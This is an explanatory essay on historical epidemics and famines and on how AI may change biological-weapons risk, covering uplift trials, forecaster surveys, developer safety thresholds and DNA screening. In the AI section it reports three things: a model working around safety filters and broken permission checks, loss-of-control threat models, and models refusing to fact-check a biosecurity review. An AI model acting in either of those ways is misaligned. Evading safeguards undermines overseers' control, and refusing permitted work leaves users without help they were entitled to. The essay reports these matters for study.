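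In *Human ectoparasite transmission of the plague during the Second Pandemic*, Park, Dushoff and colleagues (2018) object that the study never tested a mixture of routes, although a patient bitten by a rat flea can develop plague in the lungs and start coughing. The models for rats and coughing also left out the delay before an infected flea or person becomes infectious, which may have made them fit the data worse. In *Epidemiology of Plague*, Benedictow (2019) rejects the approach altogether, partly because other researchers had used a similar model to "prove" that a virus related to Ebola caused the Black Death. He also argues that human blood rarely contains enough plague bacteria to infect the insects that feed on it.

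From later laboratory work, Bland, Long and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Yersinia pestis can infect the Pawlowsky glands of human body lice* that body lice can pass on plague and may have contributed to past epidemics, but that human fleas are poor carriers. Lice are therefore a plausible route, though this doesn't show how many people they infected. A mixture of routes fits the evidence at least as well as any single one.

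Whether plague depended on rats affects the death toll, because most Europeans lived in the countryside. A disease that spreads directly between people usually does most damage in crowded towns. Benedictow argues that plague did more damage in the countryside because it depended on rats, and he uses this to explain how it could have killed 60% of Europeans. Krauer and colleagues found higher attack rates in smaller places, though villages that lost only a few people to plague were less likely to leave a record.

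### The pace across Europe

The Black Death spread quickly because ships carried it. Benedictow estimates that plague moved about 40 km a day by sea, up to 2 km a day along the busiest roads, and 0.6 km a day along minor ones. At 2 km a day, it would have taken four years to travel the roughly 3,000 km from Crimea to southern England, but it arrived about a year after the Italians left the Crimean port of Kaffa.

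The Black Death reached Constantinople in May 1347, and Alexandria and Marseilles by September. A ship from Bordeaux brought it to the Dorset coast around 8 May 1348, when the epidemic in Italy was still at an early stage. It was in Oslo that autumn, before it had got far into southern Germany. Each port became a new centre of infection, so the disease spread from several places at once. Benedictow estimates that townspeople took six or seven weeks to realise that an epidemic had begun, long enough for an infected ship to sail more than 1,500 km.

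Cold weather stopped the plague in the north each winter, but it usually broke out again in spring. It entered Russia from the west in late 1351, ravaged Moscow in 1353, and petered out at the border of the Mongol state to the south, close to where it had started seven years before.

### Why it stopped and came back

The first wave of plague ended partly because there were no new places left for it to spread to. It is less clear why outbreaks ended within each town. Measles dies down when most people are immune after having had it, but Benedictow writes that plague survivors gain only weak and brief immunity. Historical sources mention people who caught plague two or three times in the same epidemic. If rats were the main carriers, an outbreak could also have ended because too few rats were left.

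Plague returned around 1360. Chroniclers called this wave the children's plague, which would make sense if adults who had survived the Black Death still had some protection. *Methods for calculating credible intervals for ratios of beta distributions*, a study of deaths during the plague years, reports that at East Smithfield in London, the cemetery thought to date from 1361 contains about the same proportion of children as the one from 1349. This is a reason to doubt that the later wave killed a larger share of children.

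Researchers also disagree about where the later waves came from. *14th century Yersinia pestis genomes support emergence of pestis secunda within Europe* traces the second wave to bacteria already on the continent. Alfani (2023), in *A step forward toward solving the main mysteries*, considers it reasonable to conclude from Europe's climate and wildlife that western and central Europe had no lasting reservoir. If so, traders must have kept bringing plague back. *Eighteenth century Yersinia pestis genomes reveal the long-term persistence* identifies a source, now probably extinct, that could have supplied epidemics until the mid-eighteenth century, but does not determine where it was.

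No one knows why plague eventually left Europe. Alfani lists changes in the animals that carried it, changes in the bacterium, and better public health as possible reasons. Plague came back from Asia in 1899, but Bramanti, Dean and colleagues (2019) report in *The Third Plague Pandemic in Europe* that this time it was gone by the 1940s.

### Epidemics in the Americas

The Black Death was one disease that spread across a continent in a few years, but in the Americas many diseases struck one after another for centuries. *Virgin Soils Revisited* (Jones, 2003) lists diseases that the peoples of the Americas seem to have escaped before 1492, including smallpox, measles, influenza, bubonic plague, diphtheria, typhus, cholera, scarlet fever, whooping cough and malaria. Europeans and the Africans they enslaved brought these diseases across the Atlantic.

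The diseases then travelled along existing trade routes, often ahead of the invaders. Smallpox came to Mexico with Hernán Cortés and reached the Inca empire before Francisco Pizarro did. In 1614 the English captain John Smith found the New England coast "well inhabited", but five years later another captain found empty settlements. Fenn's *The Great Smallpox Epidemic* recounts that in 1792 the navigator George Vancouver came upon deserted villages on the Pacific coast, overgrown with weeds and scattered with human bones.

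A series of epidemics can shrink a population by 90% even if no single one kills nearly that share. If each epidemic kills 40% of the people and the population does not regrow before the next, four of them leave 13% of the original population. Jones thinks some regions may instead have shrunk steadily, by 2–3% a year, while others clearly collapsed within a few years.

The dying ended at different times for different peoples. Many declined for about a century and then began to recover. The native people of the Bahamas died out, while the Navajo, in what is now the south-western United States, grew in number after Europeans arrived.

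### The virgin soil debate

In 1976 the historian Alfred Crosby gave the most influential explanation for these losses. He defined a virgin soil epidemic as one that strikes people who have had no previous contact with the disease and are therefore "immunologically almost defenseless". Later writers, most famously Jared Diamond in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, added that Europeans had evolved genetic resistance that the peoples of the Americas lacked. Crosby had played down genetic weakness and put more weight on a lack of childhood exposure, hunger and social chaos.

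Jones distinguishes two claims that people make with the phrase "no immunity". The first is about acquired immunity, the protection a person gains by surviving an infection. Here the case for virgin soil is strong, at least for smallpox and measles. Most Europeans caught these diseases as children, when many infections are milder, and could not catch them again. Where nobody had been exposed, adults and children fell ill together, and too few healthy people remained to nurse the sick or tend the crops. The same thing happened to Europeans in Iceland, where smallpox returned in 1707 after a long absence and killed 18,000 of about 50,000 people within a year.

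The claim about inherited immunity has much less support. In 1968 the geneticist James Neel studied the first measles outbreak among isolated Yanomami communities in the Amazon. Many people died, but he found no sign of an inborn weakness. The immunologist Francis Black later found that Amazonian peoples responded normally to measles and to several vaccines, but he suggested a different genetic disadvantage. Indigenous people in the Americas are unusually similar in some immune genes, so a virus that adapts to one person may be better adapted to the next. Jones considers this plausible but unproven for the historical epidemics, and thinks it may never be testable because populations have mixed for five centuries.

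Jones attributes much of the death toll to what colonisation did to people who were already ill or at risk. Malnutrition weakens the immune system, and a village that missed a planting or a hunt because of one epidemic was weaker when the next arrived. When smallpox reached the Mandan of the northern Plains in 1837, they had been short of food since the winter, and cold rain had confined them to crowded lodges. Similar conditions also killed Europeans and their descendants. Measles killed more than 20% of the soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War, and 40% during the siege of Paris in 1870–71.

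His main evidence is that losses varied so much between places. After contact, the coast of Peru lost 98% of its people, while the Peruvian highlands lost 71%. But altitude and isolation also affect which diseases reach people and how well they spread, which weakens this comparison. A better one is between Hawaii and Samoa, where similar peoples met similar colonisers. The Hawaiians suffered more, which the researcher Stephen Kunitz attributes to settlers seizing their land.

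*Beyond Germs*, a 2015 collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, goes further. It argues that disease was not necessarily the main cause of depopulation, according to Decker's summary in *Devastation beyond germs* (2017). Kelton contends that colonial war and violence reduced the Cherokee population more than smallpox did, and other chapters blame forced labour and the mission system in Florida and the Southwest. Jones's 2003 article, however, gives infectious disease the dominant role.

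The book's cases come mostly from the present-day United States, and its one chapter on Mexico does not directly discuss disease. Estimates of North America's population before contact run from 2 to 12 million, so even if the authors are right about every case, their cases do not explain most of the deaths in a hemisphere of about 60 million people. Decker, a medical geographer who accepts much of their argument, wishes they had included demographers and experts on infectious disease.

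The two explanations account for different parts of the formula. A lack of acquired immunity explains why attack rates were so high and why everyone fell ill at once. Hunger, war and enslavement raised the share of the sick who died and kept the population from recovering. Even the Peruvian highlands lost 71% of their people, so the whole hemisphere must have shared some cause. Jones accepts that it could have been a shared biological weakness, or the hunger and upheaval that colonisation brought almost everywhere.

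### Influenza in 1918

The 1918 influenza spread over most of the inhabited world within a year. Pandemic influenza begins when different strains of the virus combine into a new one that few people can resist. Nobody is sure where the 1918 pandemic started. A fairly mild wave came in the spring of 1918, then a deadly one in the autumn and another early in 1919. Wartime troop movements helped spread the disease.

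Unusually for influenza, the virus killed many healthy young adults. Bacteria often infected lungs that the virus had already damaged, and doctors had no antibiotics to treat these infections. The pandemic faded as more people became immune, and descendants of the virus kept circulating as seasonal influenza. Influenza's death rate depends heavily on where an outbreak occurs. Jones reports rates from 2.5% to 25% in epidemics among South Pacific islanders.

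### What limits an epidemic

Immunity can stop an epidemic even if nobody does anything about it. In the simplest standard model, people mix evenly, nobody enters or leaves, and nobody catches the disease twice. If each early case infects *R* other people, the final attack rate *A* satisfies:

**A = 1 − e^(−R × A)**

The term *e^(−R × A)* is the chance that a person is not infected by anyone who catches the disease. The epidemic infects 31% of people if *R* is 1.2, 80% if it is 2, and 94% if it is 3. With an *R* of 2, cases start to fall once half the population is immune, but people already infected go on infecting others. To kill a tenth of humanity today, a disease that infected 80% of people would have to kill one in eight of them, which is about thirty times the fatality rate for COVID-19 in the table above.

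The model suits measles far better than plague, which has animal hosts and leaves survivors poorly protected. Few large populations are now as isolated as the Americas were in 1492, so a whole hemisphere is unlikely to be unexposed to a familiar disease, though everyone could be unexposed to a new one. Vaccines can provide immunity without the illness, but only after someone has developed, made and distributed them.

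Distance used to protect people much more than it does now. Benedictow thinks Iceland and Finland escaped the Black Death because they had tiny populations and little outside contact. On a long voyage, an infection could also run its course before the ship reached port. Today a passenger can cross the world in a day, before feeling ill. The Black Death took about six years to spread from Crimea to Moscow by way of western Europe, whereas COVID-19 had reached every inhabited continent about two months after doctors identified the first cases.

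People can restore some of that distance by changing their behaviour. In 1918 American Samoa turned ships away and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. People in the fourteenth century had little idea what to do. Many thought it sinful to avoid God's punishment, and those who fled often took infected fleas with them. Today laboratories can identify a new microbe within days or weeks, and governments can warn people who haven't yet seen anyone die. A deadlier disease would probably frighten people into avoiding each other sooner, which would reduce the share of people infected, unless it spread widely before anyone fell seriously ill.

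Medicine mainly lowers the fatality rate. Antibiotics cure most cases of plague if patients get them early, and simple rehydration saves most people with severe cholera. When doctors first identified AIDS in the early 1980s, HIV, the virus that causes it, killed nearly everyone it infected. Drugs now prevent about 1.5 million AIDS deaths a year, according to Our World in Data. But effective combinations arrived only in the mid-1990s, and HIV had killed about 33 million people by 2022. Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, but millions of people died before they could get one.

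## What AI changes about the risk from disease

Almost none of the great plagues of the past were deliberate, but governments now worry that someone could use AI to help start an epidemic on purpose. In October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

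People often merge three separate claims about how AI changes the risk from disease. The first is that AI helps more people try to cause an epidemic, by making existing knowledge easier to use. The second is that AI makes the worst possible outcome worse, by helping to create a disease more harmful than any known one. The third is that an AI system might cause an epidemic without any human instigator. Most of the evidence, including all the controlled trials, concerns the first claim.

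### Whether AI helps more people try

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews published research, with advice from more than 100 independent experts. It concludes that AI systems can give detailed information relevant to biological weapons, and that they match or beat experts on many tests of the relevant knowledge. In one study, a model did better than 94% of specialists on questions about laboratory problems. But the report finds "substantial uncertainty" about how much this raises the risk. Studying weapons-making directly could break the law or an international treaty, so researchers usually measure how much AI helps with harmless substitute tasks.

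Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with their other tools, usually the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of uplift in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had eight weeks to attempt five tasks in an equipped laboratory.

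Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team monitored. Yet people using AI rated it less helpful as the weeks passed, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

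The result surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%.

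The models in that trial are now well over a year old. Researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND read the participants' conversations with them and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that needed no manual skill (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the low uplift was partly a failure of the 2025 models, and a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. Better advice may not lead to many more successes, though, since people also have to carry it out.

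Results from other studies vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which people using AI without safeguards did substantially better on substitute tasks than people with only the internet, while earlier studies mostly found small or insignificant effects. Hong and colleagues add that earlier hands-on trials were rare, and were either short or limited to ten people or fewer. Together, the studies suggest that the models of 2025 gave novices modest help with practical work, but they don't show how much help the models of late 2026 would give.

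Some evidence also comes from real use. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are doing research with both peaceful and harmful uses and routinely get round its access controls. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote its conclusion that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. The company banned the accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The users were researchers, so the cases provide little evidence about whether AI makes novices dangerous.

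### What forecasters make of it

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey on the subject. The survey asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached particular levels of ability.

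The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

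Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters a very similar question after the model had passed the test, and the median was still 0.3% a year, so the 1.5% figure shouldn't be taken as the current risk. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the laboratory trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%. The experts in the earlier survey had apparently expected good test scores to mean more in practice than the trial later suggested.

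Stronger evidence of uplift would change these forecasts. If a new trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, the figure would be 1.3%. But the forecasters thought such results were unlikely soon. They expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their estimates of the risk also varied widely. In the first survey, a quarter put it at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more.

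Security specialists sound more worried, though they answered a vaguer question. Bettelheim and Owens report that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and 70 per cent thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Experts could agree with that whether they believe AI doubles a tiny risk or expect a disaster.

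### Whether AI raises the worst possible outcome

If AI only helped more people to misuse a known disease, attacks might become more frequent, but the worst attacks would be about as bad as before. They would become worse only if AI helped someone make a disease that spread further, killed a larger share of the infected or was harder to treat.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how researchers used an AI model to design the full genetic code of a heavily modified virus, which infects bacteria and not people. The report also says that some models can produce designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. But AI-generated designs often fail, and scientists have to test them in a laboratory to find out which work.

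Anthropic assesses this danger separately from help for novices. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its most capable model in September 2026, Anthropic concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts whose skills are the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. For the earlier Mythos 5, it had called the same judgement much less clear than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups.

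EconoTimes reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to carry out a complex design task from start to finish. At present the public depends heavily on Anthropic's own judgement about its most consequential threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, urges the company to develop new tests with other organisations, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

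A more basic uncertainty is how hard it would be to create a pathogen both deadly and contagious enough to cause a huge epidemic. The 169 forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament disagreed about this, according to Bridget Williams and the institute. Tests of AI models cannot settle the question, because even a perfect assistant could not help someone make a pathogen that is biologically impossible.

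### Whether an AI might act without a human instigator

A misaligned AI system might try to kill people to achieve a goal, even though nobody had asked it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a form of loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. The system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and access to an environment where it could do damage. The report finds that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level required. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think such systems will never be capable enough or that monitoring would catch them in time.

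The evidence about AI behaviour is mostly indirect. In rare cases, Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks while trying to finish a user's task. The company found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own, but it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

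An AI system would also need people or automated laboratories to do the physical work. This is less of an obstacle than it was, because AI agents can already operate some laboratory equipment. But starting an epidemic in secret would take much more than running equipment for a scientist, and the studies of novices are not evidence about whether a system would try to. The argument depends much more on how future systems might behave than on anything current systems have done.

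### What developers have declared

The leading AI developers have each published a policy that calls for stronger protections when models have dangerous abilities. Most of their declarations about biology were precautions, made because the company could not rule out a danger.

| Developer and model | Declaration on biological risk | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold | First release under the company's "AI Safety Level 3" protections |
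| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking (2025) | Treated as "High" capability | First use of the safeguards for that level |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (2025) | Set off an early warning for its threshold | Additional protections |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Can help people with basic training make known weapons; cannot replace rare experts | Filters on the public version; vetted access to the less restricted one |

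The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the three companies' decisions in 2025. OpenAI has since given the same "High" rating to GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for speed, according to Tokenfeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced its first "Critical" rating, one level above "High", for GPT-6 Astra. But that rating was for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which does not discuss biology.

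Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers helping people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers novel ones. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it later concluded the same about Mythos 5.1. The public version of Mythos 5.1, called Fable 5.1, blocks risky requests in biology. Researchers can apply for access to the less restricted version through a verification programme. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, it said it would send requests detected as high-risk to an older, less capable model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*.

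These protections also get in the way of legitimate work. Turner (2026) asked AI agents to check the facts in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, his review of how far test scores are from measuring real danger. Nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject, so he checked them himself.

### The sceptics' case

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained through repetition. Sceptics argue that a chatbot cannot supply it, and the low success rates in Hong and colleagues' trial support them. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard. Beginners can learn, and the later reanalysis of the trial suggests that some of the beginners' failures came from bad advice. The need for tacit knowledge is still a good reason to doubt that AI will soon make most novices dangerous,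 but it is less reassuring about people who already have training.

An attacker also needs equipment and regulated materials. The participants in the trial had a full laboratory and everything they needed, yet more than nine in ten still failed, so the trial probably makes the whole task look easier than it would be for someone working alone. But getting materials remains an obstacle only if companies and governments keep restricting access to them, and those restrictions would hardly hold back a state.

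Testing is another difficulty, because a design made on a computer may not work. AI does not remove the need for experiments, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that checking AI-generated designs is much faster than creating designs by hand. AI agents can also speed up the cycle of designing and testing. This helps most when a team already has a good laboratory, so here too AI seems likely to help well-resourced groups more than lone attackers.

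The most important objection may be that very few people who could cause mass death want to. Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought that biological weapons had little strategic value, since they are hard to aim and other weapons are easier to use. Most found no case of a non-state group killing even 1,000 people with such weapons. The Japanese state killed at least that many in biological attacks on China during the Second World War.

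Some forecasters answered that a state without nuclear weapons might want a biological one as a deterrent, and that a few groups might want to kill everyone. The rarity of people who want to cause mass death also offers less protection as more people gain the skills to do it. Suppose that one person in ten million were determined to cause mass death. Among 100,000 people with the necessary skills, there would be about a 1% chance of finding such a person. If AI raised the number with those skills to 10 million, there would probably be at least one. These numbers are invented, and people who want to cause mass death may be less likely than others to acquire the skills.

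### Detection, vaccines and DNA screening

AI can also help stop epidemics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes better detection of pathogens and faster development of vaccines and drugs as a key part of the response, especially because safeguards on AI models are imperfect. These measures also work against natural outbreaks, and they can save lives even if nobody knows who started an epidemic or why.

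If cases double every week, an outbreak that health officials detect two weeks sooner is a quarter of the size when they begin to respond. AI may also shorten the search for a vaccine, but trials, manufacturing and delivery still take time. According to the report, other measures that could probably reduce the risk include drugs that work against many viruses, which doctors could use before a vaccine exists, and ways of reducing the spread of disease indoors. In the 2022 tournament, several forecasters thought that creating a dangerous pathogen would be easier than defending against one, although most expected medicine to keep improving.

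Another defence is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which companies make for laboratories to use in ordinary research. The companies check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a dangerous virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. So the experts thought these protections together could remove most of the added risk.

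The US government has promoted DNA screening mainly through its research funding. A 2024 framework directed federally funded laboratories to buy from companies that screen, and an executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, argues that the rules on DNA screening, AI safety and risky research were still incomplete in September 2026. She notes that Anthropic blocked the five cases voluntarily. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

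Lone attackers and state programmes call for different defences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of protection. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter instead. Screening addresses the concern that AI will help more people attempt an attack, but it does much less to stop a government with its own laboratories.

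Scientists can also agree not to pursue a line of research. In December 2024, 38 scientists published an appeal in the journal *Science* asking researchers not to try to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. As of 2026, the appeal has no legal force of its own and works only as long as researchers and funders choose to follow it.

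### From 100,000 deaths to a tenth of humanity

Almost all of this evidence concerns events far smaller than a catastrophe. The survey questions are about epidemics that kill 100,000 people, and a tenth of humanity is 8,300 times that number. COVID-19 killed about 270 times as many people as the surveys' threshold, and would have had to kill about 31 times as many as it did to reach a tenth of humanity.

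The risk of people causing an epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity depends heavily on how quickly such epidemics become rarer as they get larger, which no one knows. Suppose, for illustration, that the annual risk of one with 100,000 deaths really were 1.5%. The annual risk of one that killed a tenth of humanity would be about one in 5,000 if every tenfold increase in deaths made an epidemic three times rarer, but about one in 550,000 if it made an epidemic ten times rarer. The surveys do not show which is closer, or whether the risk would fall that regularly.

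More attempts would raise the risk of a catastrophe only if some of them could kill a tenth of humanity. Even a disease that infected 80% of humanity would have to kill one in eight of the people it infected to do that. None of the laboratory trials tested whether AI could help anyone make such a disease. Anthropic's assessments of novel weapons come closest, and the company seems to be growing less sure of its conclusions. But the assessments measure how much a model can help an expert, and an epidemic's death toll also depends on biology and on how people respond.

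This makes the choice of participants in the trials a problem. Novices are the easiest people to study, and AI could make many more of them capable of harm. But skilled teams with money and laboratories seem more likely than novices to cause, with AI's help, an epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity. The public knows much less about how AI would help these teams, partly because governments often classify what they know about states' use of AI.

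## Famine, and what AI could do to food supply

A famine is an episode of extreme hunger in which death rates rise, from starvation or from diseases that hunger makes worse. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) uses roughly this definition.

People can starve because their region has too little food, or because they have lost the means to get the food that is there. The economist Amartya Sen called the second an entitlement failure. AI could contribute to both causes. A long power failure would reduce the amount of food, and mass unemployment would leave people unable to buy the food in the shops.

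### Who can get food

*Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) explains starvation by what people own and what they can exchange it for. A farmer can eat what he grows, but other people have to sell their labour or goods, or rely on gifts, inheritance or state benefits. Sen defines a person's "exchange entitlement" as all the combinations of goods he could get in exchange for what he owns, including his labour. If none of those combinations contains enough food, he will starve unless he receives charity.

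A poor harvest can put people in this position by making food more expensive, but so can losing their jobs, wages falling behind prices, or other people growing richer and bidding up the price of food. The same price rise can affect equally poor neighbours differently. A sharecropper can eat the part of the crop he receives, while barbers, weavers and labourers on fixed money wages have to buy food at the market price.

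### Bengal in 1943

Sen's best-known case is the 1943 famine that killed two to three million people in Bengal, then a province of British India. The official inquiry blamed a serious shortage of rice. Sen used the inquiry's own figures to show that the rice supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. After he added wheat and allowed for population growth, the supply per person was still 9% higher than in 1941.

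Wages had fallen far behind prices. In the district of Birbhum, the price of rice rose more than fivefold between December 1941 and May 1943, while the daily wage of an unskilled farm worker rose by 35%. A day's work bought about a quarter as much rice as before. Labourers earned much of their income at planting and harvest, so many had to live through the spring on wages they had earned in the winter, before the price of rice tripled. The government subsidised food in Calcutta, and starving villagers walked there to beg. In October 1943, relief organisations disposed of 3,363 bodies in the city.

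Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, argues that Bengal really was short of food. A normal harvest of 9 million tons provided fewer than 2,000 calories a day for each adult man or the equivalent, so the province had little to spare. In late 1942 a cyclone and a fungal disease damaged the main rice crop. In February 1943 a provincial minister estimated that Bengal would produce 6.9 million tons of rice and needed 9.3 million. A leading merchant put the shortage at only 1 million tons, and Ó Gráda thinks the true figure can no longer be determined.

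Officials insisted that there was enough rice and that merchants and farmers were hoarding it. In August 1943, 2,850 officers searched 250,000 premises in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah for hoards and found about a month's food. An earlier search of the countryside had found some 300,000 tons, hardly any of it surplus. Ó Gráda adds that if traders had been holding back large stocks, prices would have fallen further when the next harvest came in.

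He blames the famine mainly on wartime priorities. Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for India, asked the war cabinet for ships to carry grain, but the cabinet offered small shipments in July and refused in September to divert more ships. Other Indian provinces were also reluctant to help. Under an official plan, they were to send Bengal 370,000 tons of rice in a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months.

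These objections weaken Sen's claim about supply more than his account of how people starve. The harvest failed worst in western Bengal, but nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths were in the east, and Ó Gráda accepts that this partly supports Sen. A shortage of a million tons was about a ninth of what Bengal needed, and imports could have covered it in peacetime. The shortage helped make rice expensive, and labourers were among those least able to afford it because the buying power of their wages had collapsed.

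### Why infections do most of the killing

In most famines, the great majority of victims die of infectious or other illnesses rather than directly of starvation, according to Our World in Data's *Why do far fewer people die in famines today?*. Hunger weakens people's resistance to disease and drives them to leave home in search of food, crowd into camps and cities, and drink dirty water. Environment & Society Portal's *Epidemics*, an account of famines under British rule in India, describes how migrants spread malaria as they moved in and out of areas where it was common. Once an epidemic started, it also killed people who had enough to eat.

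In a famine, people keep dying of disease after the food shortage ends. Sen finds that starvation in Bengal was worst between July and September 1943, but the death rate peaked in December, as farmers were bringing in an excellent harvest. Vaccines, clean water and basic medicine can therefore save many lives even before more food arrives. But a disaster that cut off food, water and hospitals together would take away that protection.

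### The Great Leap famine, step by step

China's famine of 1959–61 was an exception because most of its victims starved. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) notes that other scholars credit earlier public health campaigns, the insecticide DDT and limits on travel with keeping infections down.

The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China rapidly, began in 1958. By the end of the decade the state had abolished private farming, banned grain markets and forbidden households to store grain. Villagers ate in communal kitchens and could not leave to find food elsewhere. Each autumn the state took grain from the villages to feed the cities, build up reserves and pay for foreign equipment.

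Local leaders who wanted promotion or feared punishment exaggerated their harvests. A political purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who might have corrected the figures, and Mao and his followers refused to believe reports of poor crops. In 1959 grain production per person fell by 15%. Bad weather was one cause, but the government had also moved farm workers into industry and weakened people's incentives to farm. That year the state took a 28% larger share of the harvest than in 1958.

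In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of a possible famine. His colleagues ignored him, and the state went on exporting grain. Exports were only about 2% of production in the late 1950s, so stopping them would not have made up for the poor harvest. But the food stores in many villages ran out early in 1960, and the death rate peaked in the following months.

The government did not begin a systematic response until that summer. It sent workers back to their villages, let families grow some food for themselves and sometimes ignored the black market. The 1960 harvest was poor too, because farmers were weak from hunger and people had eaten the seed grain. The government finally ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. It used up 30 million tons of reserves, enough to give over 150 million people a full diet for a year, and began to import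 more grain than it exported.

### Where people died in China

Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed 804 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. It seems doubtful that people could survive on 804 calories a day for months, but the average was above 1,871 as well. Mass starvation was therefore possible only if some villages had far less food than others.

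They compared death rates in 19 provinces to find out which places suffered most. They did not trust the official harvest figures, so they estimated each province's production from its weather, land and rural population. In normal years, production per person had no clear relationship with the death rate. During the famine, death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more food per person. Census data from 511 counties showed a similar pattern. Where conditions for growing grain were good, unusually few people born around the time of the famine were still alive in 1990.

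The explanation they propose is the way the state set its grain quotas. Officials estimated what each place would produce from past harvests, often from two or more years earlier, and tried to take everything above what the villagers needed. They could not easily change a quota after a bad harvest. The numbers in this table are invented, but they show the effect on two counties that each need 100 units of grain:

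| | Fertile county | Poor county |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 110 |
| Quota set in advance | 100 | 10 |
| Actual harvest, 15% smaller | 170 | 93.5 |
| Grain left to eat | 70 | 83.5 |

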